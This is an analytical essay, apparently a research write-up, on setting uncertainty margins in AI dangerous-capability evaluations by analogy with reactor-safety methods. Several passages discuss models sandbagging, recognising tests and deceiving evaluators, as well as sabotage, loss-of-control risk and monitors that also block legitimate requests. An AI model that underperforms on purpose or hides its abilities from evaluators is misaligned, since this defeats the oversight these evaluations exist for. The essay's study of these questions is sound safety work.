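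A single overall score can hide differences that matter for safety. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, Fable leads 167 to 164. An evaluator concerned with hacking who relied on the overall score could rank the two models in the wrong order.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more fundamental objection that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same warming as a rise from 30 to 40, but nobody knows whether a model that goes from 150 to 155 on the index has improved as much as one that goes from 155 to 160. The curve in the equation determines the size of the units, and other curves can fit the data equally well. Lewis argues that even a perfect scale for answering benchmark questions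 might relate to useful ability in an unknown, uneven way.

Although time horizons are measured in a standard unit, hours, Lewis points out that treating them as proportional to capability leads to an odd conclusion. METR's estimate rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so one minor version would have added more capability than all previous AI progress combined. He suspects that the time humans need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, in which case steady progress in ability would appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

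Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found direct evidence of uneven units. They reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

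Lewis also questions the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. Benchmarks released since then concentrate on mathematics, coding and reasoning, and by his calculation they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's test has a similar shift between its very short tasks and its longer ones. Steady progress could therefore look like a sudden speed-up on both measures. He calls the evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not be general.

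How much this harms a safety evaluation depends on how the evaluator uses the number. Lewis accepts that the measures usually put models in roughly the right order, and a BEPU verdict requires little more than that. If the upper limit for a model is 160 and experts have placed the threshold at 165, stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the model below the threshold. The size of the margin is less reliable, because five points may represent a lot of capability at one place on the scale and very little at another. Ratios of speed also depend on the scale. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold is such a ratio, which helps explain why it changed so much when METR revised its assumption about task difficulty.

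### From a test score to a distribution of harm

A capability threshold is a stand-in for harm, and an evaluator can try to estimate the harm itself. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step method from the nonprofit SaferAI, which they have applied mostly to cyberattacks. The figures below are invented to show how the steps fit together.

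The analyst first chooses a scenario, such as criminal groups extorting small companies, and breaks it into factors that someone can estimate. Murray and colleagues use the number of groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 20% chance of breaking in, then a 50% chance of spreading through the network, then a 10% chance of getting paid, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage. The analyst then calculates the risk without AI, which is 100 × 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $10 million a year.

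Next, the analyst picks an indicator that might predict how much a model helps, such as its score on a set of hacking challenges. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if criminals had a model with a given score. Murray and colleagues use a procedure in which experts give their own estimates, discuss them, and then revise them. If the experts do this for several possible scores, the analyst can reuse the answers for later models. Three experts might respond like this to a score of 40%:

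| | Attempts per group | Chance of breaking in | Chance of spreading | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 20% | 50% | $10 million |
| Expert A | 10 | 30% | 50% | $15 million |
| Expert B | 20 | 40% | 50% | $40 million |
| Expert C | 50 | 40% | 75% | $150 million |

The experts agree on the score, but their damage estimates differ tenfold. Each is also unsure of their own estimate. We assume that each expert's uncertainty is lognormal, with 90% confidence that the true damage is within a factor of three of their estimate.

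The last step combines everything by simulation. If the computer picks an expert at random each time and draws a value from that expert's distribution, the median is about $42 million and the 95th percentile is about $300 million. An analyst could instead average the logarithms of the three estimates and apply the same threefold uncertainty to the result. The median hardly changes, at $45 million, but the 95th percentile drops to $134 million. If the 95th percentile had to stay below $200 million a year, the model would fail by the first method and pass by the second. Averaging treats the experts' disagreement as noise that cancels out. When only one of them can be right about how criminals behave, keeping the disagreement in the range is safer and more honest.

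Murray and colleagues argue that such numbers are easier to correct than words. If a model of the risk predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses do not change, reviewers can see that something is wrong, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute. They acknowledge that little data exists so far on harm caused by AI. Losses from cybercrime could provide a check on such predictions within a year or two, but biological attacks are so rare that the absence of one would be weak evidence about whether the estimate was right.

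### What each interval includes

| Interval | Sampling error | Choice of tasks | Elicitation | Transfer to real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, simple formula | Only if questions are unrelated | No | No | No |
| Benchmark score, corrected for groups | Yes | No | No | No |
| METR's time horizon | Yes | Only among tasks like its own | No | No |
| Quantitative risk model | Only if the analyst carries it over from the score | If the experts allow for it | If the experts allow for it | Yes, by expert judgment |

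To improve elicitation before a test, METR tries different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and checks whether the model had enough tokens. But the interval only describes results with the chosen setup, and even a routine change of setup can shift the estimate. When METR ran the same tasks on a new software platform, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and its estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes. Some of the difference was due to chance, though o3 did significantly better on the old platform.

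Evidence suggests that benchmarks often overstate how well AI models do real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that difference may come from the extrapolation rather than the benchmarks. Lowering estimates of misuse capability by the same factor would also be risky, because criminals, unlike employees with assigned tasks, can look for targets the model handles well.

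### Would 59 elicitation attempts be enough?

In reactor analysis, Wilks's formula turns the largest of 59 random results into a 95/95 limit. An evaluator might hope to use the best score from 59 elicitation attempts in the same way, as an upper limit for 95% of all attempts.

That limit holds only if the 59 attempts are independent random draws from the attempts attackers will make, and nobody has a list of those. A red team tries what its members think of, and many of their ideas will be alike. If the 59 attempts are variations on ten basic approaches, they may be worth only ten independent draws, which would lower the confidence from 95% to 40%. If the model is sandbagging, all 59 scores could be too low. A good red team also learns from each failure. This makes it more likely to find the model's best performance, but its attempts are then no longer random, so the formula does not apply.

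Even a truly random sample can miss a rare but effective attempt. If one attempt in 100 uses a scaffold that raises the score to 90%, there is a 55% chance that 59 random attempts would all miss it. The resulting limit could still be valid, because 99% of attempts score lower. But if attackers make 500 attempts, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one will use the scaffold, and whoever finds it can publish it for everyone else. The evaluator would need 2,995 random attempts to show with 95% confidence that no more than one attempt in 1,000 would beat the best score in the sample.

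The 59-run rule is more useful for sampling tasks. If an evaluator draws 59 tasks at random from a large catalog of dangerous tasks and the model fails them all, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model would succeed at less than 5% of the catalog with the same prompts and tools. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 tasks. Similarly, METR thinks that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

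An evaluator could therefore separate the two jobs. The red team would first use practice tasks to search as hard as it can for the best way to elicit the model's capabilities. It would then freeze that method, as reactor analysts freeze their program, before anyone draws the 59 tasks. This would give a proper statistical limit for that one method, but the evaluator would still have to estimate how much a better method could add.

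## Deciding when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

The range of a realistic estimate often includes the threshold. The evaluator then can't say whether the model has crossed it, only that a crossing cannot be ruled out. Because this is a statement about the evidence, better tests could settle the matter without any change to the model.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out and rule-in evaluations. A rule-out evaluation should show that a model is below a capability threshold because it fails at something it would need to be able to do. A rule-in evaluation should show that the model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run because they set a higher bar and usually need a trial with human participants. On a test of long virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling the capability out and a score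 above 80% as ruling it in, and evaluates further if the score is in between.

When test results leave doubt, a conservative rule requires safeguards unless the developer has ruled the capability out. A score of 65% would then trigger safeguards, at least until further tests ruled the capability out. If the developer instead waited for proof that the model had crossed the threshold, the same score would not trigger them, and careless testing would make a release easier because it would be less likely to produce that proof.

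### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released two models that month and applied ASL-3 only to the larger one, Opus 4.

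| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in novices' weapon plans | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Out below 50%, in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Out below 50%, in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% ± 13% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. The resulting ratio of 2.53 is within the acceptable limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

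A rough calculation supports that decision. If the ± figures are standard deviations between participants and each group had eight people, the 95% upper limit on the ratio is about 3.5 for Opus 4 and 2.4 for Sonnet 4. Only Opus 4's upper limit is above 2.8, so best estimate plus uncertainty would have separated the two models in the same way. (If the figures are standard errors, neither model passes.)

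The evidence for clearing Sonnet 4 was less clear-cut than the verdict. Both its virology scores were in the middle zone, and Anthropic noted only that the model was below the rule-in threshold, which doesn't rule out a dangerous capability. The planning trial had also used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic relied partly on outside experts, who found that Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor. The experts saw substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some steps towards a weapon, though both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

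Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections and was adopting them as a precaution. It adds that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Kaplan said that when the company could not rule out the risk, "we want to bias towards caution".

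As part of the precaution, additional AI models checked what users sent to Opus 4 and what it answered. These checks used a "moderate" amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The company expected to need these protections soon anyway and wanted practice in running them, so they would have been of some use even if Opus 4 had not required them. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

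### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the agent's biological capability as High, although the company did "not have definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This wording differs from Anthropic's. A developer would also lack such evidence if its model were harmless, so OpenAI needed a further reason to treat the agent as High.

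Its reason was that earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together bring a model over the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 points above a model the developer has cleared, each new release adds 3 points, and the test cannot reliably detect a difference of less than 5 points. No release looks clearly better than the one before, yet the fourth is over the threshold. A developer that clears each model by comparing it only with the previous one would not notice that the threshold had been crossed.

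The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten questions that required an extensive literature search. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help users considerably, especially graduate students with laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months. This suggests the model helped trained people more than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High.

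OpenAI cautions that its confidence intervals may be too narrow, because they cover variation between attempts at the same problems but not all the variation between problems. An evaluator who used such an interval to rule out a capability would be overconfident.

The safeguards included two automated monitors that checked all of the agent's traffic. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, but 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI had chosen to catch more dangerous content even if that sometimes meant blocking safe uses. An OpenAI employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". The commentary *ChatGPT Agent* objects that OpenAI did not say whether it had also implemented the security controls that a High model requires. OpenAI later gave almost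 exactly the same explanation for treating gpt-5-thinking as High.

### The AI research threshold in 2026

Anthropic reached a similar position on automated research but responded differently. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

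One reason a dangerous capability can be hard to rule out is that tests become less useful as models improve. In the 2025 biology tests, even an older model that Anthropic had cleared scored above the experts on one virology benchmark, so that benchmark could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. When models pass all the easier tests, the developer has to rely on harder ones or on judgment.

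Anthropic did not treat Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold. If it had, its policy would have required it to identify in writing the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Instead, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report covered some of the same material without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. The burden was probably mostly staff time, since a report doesn't block anyone's requests.

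Two weeks later Anthropic replaced this threshold with a doubling of the pace of progress. Under the old rule, the August estimate of just under two would have counted as a crossing, because the company could not show that the estimate was far enough below the threshold. The new test depends on what the company observes or expects. On one reading, this means that the central estimate decides the result and the upper end of the range has no fixed role.

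### What the EU Code and company policies require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this problem directly. According to European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer must define measurable levels of risk and decide whether the model's risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

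| Source of uncertainty | The Code's examples |
|---|---|
| The model and other sources of risk | "capability improvements after the time of assessment" |
| The assessment | "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments" |
| The safeguards | "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" |

The first two rows correspond to compute buffers and elicitation margins. The mention of historical accuracy suggests that developers could check their old estimates, as reactor analysts check their programs against experiments. If better elicitation later raised a developer's last five scores by 10 points or more, a margin of 5 points would be hard to defend.

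Under the Code, a developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so an unresolved doubt counts against release. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Its report to the EU's AI Office must include "details of the safety margins incorporated", the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and "how the model was elicited". The report must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place to the risks "with the model fully elicited". The Code does not specify how large the margin must be or how to calculate it, so a developer could meet the wording with either stacked allowances or a calculated upper limit.

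The companies' own policies leave more room for discretion. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. OpenAI has taken precautions when it was unsure whether a model had a dangerous capability, as with ChatGPT agent, but an outsider could not have worked out from the test scores when it would do so.

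### How likely must a crossing be?

The costs of the two possible mistakes determine how much doubt should be enough. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. A false alarm, in which the developer applies safeguards that the model doesn't need, costs F. A miss, in which a dangerous model goes without them, costs M. The expected cost of applying the safeguards is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of not applying them is pM. The developer should therefore act when

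pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 1%. The loss from a miss, M, is the harm that the safeguards would have prevented minus the burden they impose. If that burden is 1 unit, which is also the loss from a false alarm, and the safeguards would prevent 100 units of harm, M is 99. If they would prevent only 50 units, M is 49 and the developer should act once the probability exceeds 2%.

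An evaluator who clears a model when its 95% upper limit is below the threshold accepts up to a 5% chance that the model crosses it. Under this rule, 5% is the right limit only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The last column below applies the rule to the earlier hypothetical model, with its threshold of 60, realistic estimate of 46 and standard deviation of about 7.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act if the probability exceeds | Upper limit to compare with the threshold | That limit for the hypothetical model |
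|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 46 |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 55 |
| 19 | 5% | 95% | 57.5 |
| 99 | 1% | 99% | 62 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 68 |

The model has about a 2.4% chance of being above 60, so the verdict changes when a miss is about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. The model passed BEPU at the 95% level but would have failed at 99%.

For Claude Opus 4, the rough calculation gives about a 30% chance that the true ratio was above 2.8. If danger began there, ASL-3 was justified as long as a miss was more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The chance that the ratio was above 5 was less than 1 in 1,000. If danger began only at 5, a miss would have to be about a thousand times as bad as a false alarm to justify ASL-3. The decision depended heavily on where between 2.8 and 5 the danger started, which the trial did not measure. These probabilities also cover only the variation between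 participants, not the uncertainty about how well a written plan predicts success in a laboratory.

The rule becomes less useful when a miss could be catastrophic. If a miss would do a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act at a probability of one in a million, and no capability test could show that the risk is lower than that. The developer would have to protect every reasonably capable model, and would gain more from making the safeguards less burdensome than from refining its tests. Less burdensome measures are justified at lower probabilities, provided they would still prevent a good part of the harm. This supports intermediate steps like Anthropic's sabotage report, if such reports reduce the risk.

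### Why a bound is sometimes enough

Conservative bounding does not give p. The hypothetical model's stacked figure of 62 is above the threshold, but the chance of a crossing could still be 20% or one in a million. To use the cost rule, the evaluator needs the distributions behind the allowances, and a calculation that uses them is BEPU. A developer that acts on the bound anyway treats any probability it has not excluded as high enough to justify safeguards. That is reasonable if the safeguards are cheap, but otherwise it can lead to the over-conservatism seen at nuclear sites.

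When the bound is well below the threshold, the evaluator needs to know only that p is too small to matter. Suppose a weaker model solves 10 of the 100 tasks. With the same allowances of 14 points for elicitation and 8 for the choice of tasks, its bound is 32. To reach the threshold of 60, it would need to gain 50 points, more than twice the 22 allowed. If a gain that large is not credible, the evaluator can stop there without estimating a distribution. Such gains are sometimes credible, since GPT-4 Turbo gained 66 points from a new scaffold. Whether a bound is "clearly below" the threshold therefore also depends on the largest gains seen on similar tests.

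### Screening first and refining near the limit

An evaluator can save effort by starting with a simple bound and doing a realistic analysis only if the result is near or above the threshold. The EU Code similarly calls for "lighter-touch model evaluations" at set points in a model's life, with deeper assessment if the results warrant it. It generally calls for state-of-the-art methods, but allows simpler ones if they can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

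In a variation on its example of the self-heating packages, the Safety Directors Forum supposes that a release would have had minor consequences and that the store would still have met its safety criteria. The assessors could then have assumed that a release would happen, with no need to show that it could not. In the original example, further analysis was worthwhile only because the cautious assumption had led to burdensome new requirements. Similarly, an AI developer that already applies strong biological safeguards to all its models may have little reason to spend months finding out whether the newest one needs them.

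The drawback of refinement is that it tends only to lower estimates. The forum advises analysts to look intensively for excessive conservatism when a calculated dose is between 20 and 40 mSv, just above the threshold of 20. This is sensible, but the forum also advises leaving a conservative result of 19 alone, so analysts look hardest for errors when the result is unwelcome and could miss errors that make a result too low.

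Suppose a model's true level is 62, just over a threshold of 60, and each analysis has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. One analysis would wrongly clear the model 34% of the time. If the developer runs up to three analyses and stops at the first pass, the chance of wrongly clearing the model rises to 72%. This assumes that each analysis is a new draw from the same error distribution. Real refinement should make the error smaller, for example by replacing a guess about elicitation with a measurement, and then the bias is smaller too. But a developer can easily describe a repeat of the same analysis as a refinement.

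Anthropic's plans in May 2025 leaned slightly this way. It was still studying whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections and might remove them. It also planned more work on Sonnet 4, but did not expect this to change its decision to release that model without them. However, Anthropic protected Opus 4 first and studied it afterwards, so a slow or mistaken analysis would not have left a dangerous model unprotected in the meantime.

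A developer can reduce the bias by deciding before the test which scores will lead to further work, and by including some scores below the threshold. In the hypothetical test, it might re-examine any upper limit between 50 and 70. It would list the refinements in advance, carry out all of them regardless of the early results, and search for optimistic assumptions as hard as for pessimistic ones. Someone without a stake in the release would still have to check that it had followed these steps.

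## Does the argument from reactor safety carry over to AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Much of this literature is about arms races, treaties and international bodies, but one of its four main topics is domestic safety regulation, which includes reactor licensing. Critics say the two fields are too different, partly because AI has so many uses and develops so fast. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, for instance by showing why a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. She accepts that copying a policy directly does require close similarity. Using BEPU for AI evaluation would mean copying a method directly, so the differences between the two fields matter for that proposal.

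Some authors draw the comparison with reactors in particular. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares reactor meltdowns with a takeover by misaligned AI, while recognizing that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, likens current AI practice to nuclear safety before 1975, when the NRC published the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. These works borrow liability rules, safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment. The case for borrowing BEPU is a further inference from the reasons the NRC gave in 1988, which concerned only reactors:

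1. Conservative methods distort decisions.
2. Analysts can validate realistic models.
3. They can quantify the remaining uncertainty.
4. There is an acceptance limit to compare the result with.
5. An independent body can check the work.
6. Regulators should therefore allow the realistic method.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, examine a similar argument for safety cases, which AI researchers justify by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues object that this reasoning works only if the researchers also adopt the techniques those industries use. For BEPU, these include comparing predictions with experiments, freezing the program before the analysis and reporting errors afterwards. A capability score with error bars but none of these techniques would have little in common with BEPU.

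### The cost of caution

Over-caution has misled nuclear operators, as with the gamma interlock that never tripped. According to the current IAEA guide to accident analysis, conservative assumptions can also cancel each other out. Something similar can happen in AI evaluation. Evaluators remove a model's refusals to avoid underestimating its capabilities, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that one way of doing this made ordinary answers noticeably worse, so the step could lower the score instead.

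An opponent of BEPU can grant all this and still prefer caution, because a mistake about AI could do far more harm than one about a reactor. The NRC could treat a large pipe break as too improbable for the choice of method to matter much, but an AI developer can't assume that misuse is so improbable. A few weeks' delay may be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe.

This objection is strong when the safeguards are cheap. When they are expensive, or when every leading model exceeds the bound, the developer also needs to know which model is more dangerous and which safeguard to build first. A bound doesn't provide that information. The premise therefore applies to AI too, although the best-documented cases of harmful over-caution come from nuclear sites rather than AI companies.

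### Validation without a theory

Reactor programs use equations for the conservation of mass, energy and momentum to calculate how water, steam and heat move. These equations help engineers apply results from a small test rig to a full-size plant. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI capability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers rely largely on the observation that more computing power and data produce more capable models. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but cannot divide a modern AI model into such parts.

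The IAEA guide appears to support this objection, because it advises against the fully conservative approach except where "scientific knowledge and experimental support is limited", and AI capability seems to fit that exception. However, the guide also says analysts should show that a conservative program predicts worse outcomes than experiments produced. An AI evaluator who knows too little to make a realistic estimate will often know too little to set a reliable bound, so the lack of a theory is a reason to distrust both methods. For example, even a 50-point margin would have been too small for GPT-4 Turbo's early hacking score.

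AI evaluators have one advantage over reactor analysts, since they can test the actual system as often as their resources allow. They need predictions mainly for what they cannot test, such as future elicitation methods and real-world harm.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can reliably forecast future capabilities. Developers could test their forecasts by checking old ones. Suppose a developer published a 95% upper limit on what better elicitation would achieve for each of 20 models, and after a year nobody had exceeded any of the limits. If the models were a random sample, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that its limits hold for at least 86% of models. It would need 59 models without a failure to make the same claim for at least 95% of models.

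Models may change too quickly for such a record to remain relevant. The UK AI Security Institute found that success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by the time of its trends report. A reactor stays in service for decades, and the NRC had 14 years of research and experience between the 1974 rule and the 1988 amendment. Frequent AI releases supply more cases to learn from, but past errors are a good guide only if new models respond to elicitation as old ones did. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained more than older ones from large token budgets. Developers could give recent models more weight and widen the range to allow for further change, which would reduce this difference from reactors but probably not remove it.

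### Ranges that depend on judgment

In aviation, designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that nobody can set a meaningful target of this kind for AI alignment, because the field lacks data on how often failures occur, clear definitions of failure and stable conditions. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts often guess at the probabilities of catastrophic AI risks because they have little empirical evidence. He recommends that analysts also use tools that do not require a probability.

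A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected more specifically that nuclear risk estimates rely much more on modeling than AI risk estimates do. The commenter pointed out that the factors SaferAI multiplies to estimate cybercrime damage affect each other, since profitable attacks would attract more attackers and heavy losses would make defenders invest more. Asking experts directly for the total damage might account for these effects better.

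SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited studies from 1988 to 1996 that favored breaking a problem into parts. It conceded that its models assume the factors are independent and defenses stay the same, and that it has not yet checked the models against real incidents. It also agreed that the risk of losing control of an AI system differs greatly from the nuclear case, and is using a more qualitative approach for that risk.

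The commenter was also right that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree about how to combine the answers, and that the calculated range leaves this disagreement out. Analysts could reveal it by also asking experts for the total, which SaferAI hopes to do.

Reactor analysts also use judgment. The IAEA prefers that they estimate a computer program's errors by comparing its results with data, but allows expert opinion as an additional input. For cybercrime, reactor safety and AI evaluation differ only in degree, because new evidence about losses arrives every year, but there may never be enough biological attacks to test an estimate of their risk.

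Wisakanto and colleagues propose using broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities when data are scarce. A band can be enough for a decision. Suppose an evaluator thinks the chance that a model has crossed a threshold is between 1% and 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act at any probability above 1%, so a narrower estimate would not change the decision. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the cut-off is 5%, which falls inside the band, so the developer needs more evidence or a cautious default.

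### Attackers who adapt and models that notice the test

Unlike escaping steam in a reactor, attackers look for the method that works best and change it when defenders respond. Touzet and colleagues describe the same problem in cybersecurity, where models built on past attacks soon become obsolete.

Reactor analysis offers a partial solution, in which analysts choose the worst pipe break and the worst single equipment failure before they sample anything at random. AI evaluators could likewise choose a severe but credible attack, then estimate realistically how well the model would perform in it. Better data would help them choose the attack, but they still would not know how attackers will respond to new defenses, so they would have to review the choice regularly.

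A more fundamental difference is that an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which fuel cladding does not do. Navaie considers this problem largely absent from high-reliability engineering, and warns that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. Sampling more tasks would not help, because the model could underperform on all of them.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, does not favor conservative bounds over best estimates, because the shortfall could exceed any fixed margin. Both methods need separate evidence that the model is performing at its full ability, such as how its score changes after training on the task. Better measurement could strengthen that evidence, but neither a margin nor a confidence interval can replace it as long as sandbagging remains plausible.

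### A limit in words and a reviewer with limited access

A reactor analyst compares the calculated temperature with a limit of 2,200 °F, but most AI thresholds are written descriptions. An evaluator could calculate a good upper bound on a test score and have no numerical threshold to compare it with. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* also criticizes written thresholds because people can interpret them differently and companies can easily revise them when they become inconvenient.

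The reactor limit, however, is a proxy for whether water can still cool the core. AI developers can choose proxies too, as Anthropic did when it set 2.8 as the acceptable ratio in its trial of bioweapon plans. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to define at least one measurable level of risk that the model has not reached for each of the main dangers it lists, but it lets them express the estimated risk in words such as "moderate".

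A good numerical limit would require studies of how test scores relate to success at the real task. Ziosi and colleagues report that evaluations with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon, and that realistic ones are often slow and expensive. More time and money could therefore reduce this difference, at least for tasks that researchers can simulate safely.

Independent review is mainly an institutional problem. The NRC could run its own programs and reject an operator's analysis. Ziosi and colleagues find little consensus on how outside assessors should examine AI models or how much access they need. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, which shows that close examination is possible, but it had no power to reject the company's conclusions.

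The case for allowing the realistic method is therefore strongest for a model's performance on a defined set of tasks with known tools, provided there is good evidence against sandbagging. For capability that attackers could add, the strength of the case depends on whether someone has measured the gains. The case is weakest for the probability that a model will escape human control. Even for reactors, the NRC allowed the realistic method without requiring it.

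### How other industries divide the work

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that all five combine deterministic and probabilistic safety analysis. In deterministic analysis, analysts check whether a system can withstand specified severe events, usually without estimating how likely those events are. In probabilistic analysis, they try to list every credible way an accident could happen and estimate the likelihood and harm of each.

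| Industry | Deterministic analysis | Probabilistic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Can the plant survive a major pipe break if a safety system also fails? | How often will each sequence of failures damage the core? |
| Aviation | Can the aircraft climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff? | How likely and how severe is each hazard? |
| Finance | Can the bank survive a severe recession? | What daily loss will a portfolio exceed only 5% of the time? |
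| Cybersecurity | How severe is a software flaw, whatever the chance that someone exploits it? | What will attacks cost in an average year? |
| US Navy submarines | Is there verified evidence that the hull withstands a given depth? | How likely are fires in a new type of battery? |

The IAEA classes BEPU as deterministic analysis, even though BEPU uses statistics. The analyst chooses an accident in advance and calculates its course. An AI evaluator who estimates what a model could do for one specified attacker does something similar. SaferAI's estimates of yearly damage from cybercrime are closer to probabilistic analysis. A developer can do both kinds of analysis, since they are used to answer different questions.

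Probabilistic analysis can find dangers that a list of severe events leaves out. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that the NRC's 1975 study attributed most of the accident risk to seemingly minor events rather than the catastrophic failures that regulators had focused on. Critics attacked the study's numbers, and the NRC partly rejected its findings in 1979. That same year, a chain of minor failures led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

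The Navy's submarine program does not accept rough probabilities as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them. But when engineers studied fires in new lithium-ion batteries, they used estimated likelihoods to improve the design. An AI developer could similarly use a rough model of harm to decide which safeguards to build first, without treating it as proof that a release is safe.

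Touzet and colleagues argue for combining the two kinds of analysis in AI. They also argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, which would require proof that the system cannot cause them. They acknowledge that developers cannot prove this for current models, because nobody can list every accident to test, models can find ways around safety rules, and evaluators cannot directly test for some dangers, such as loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

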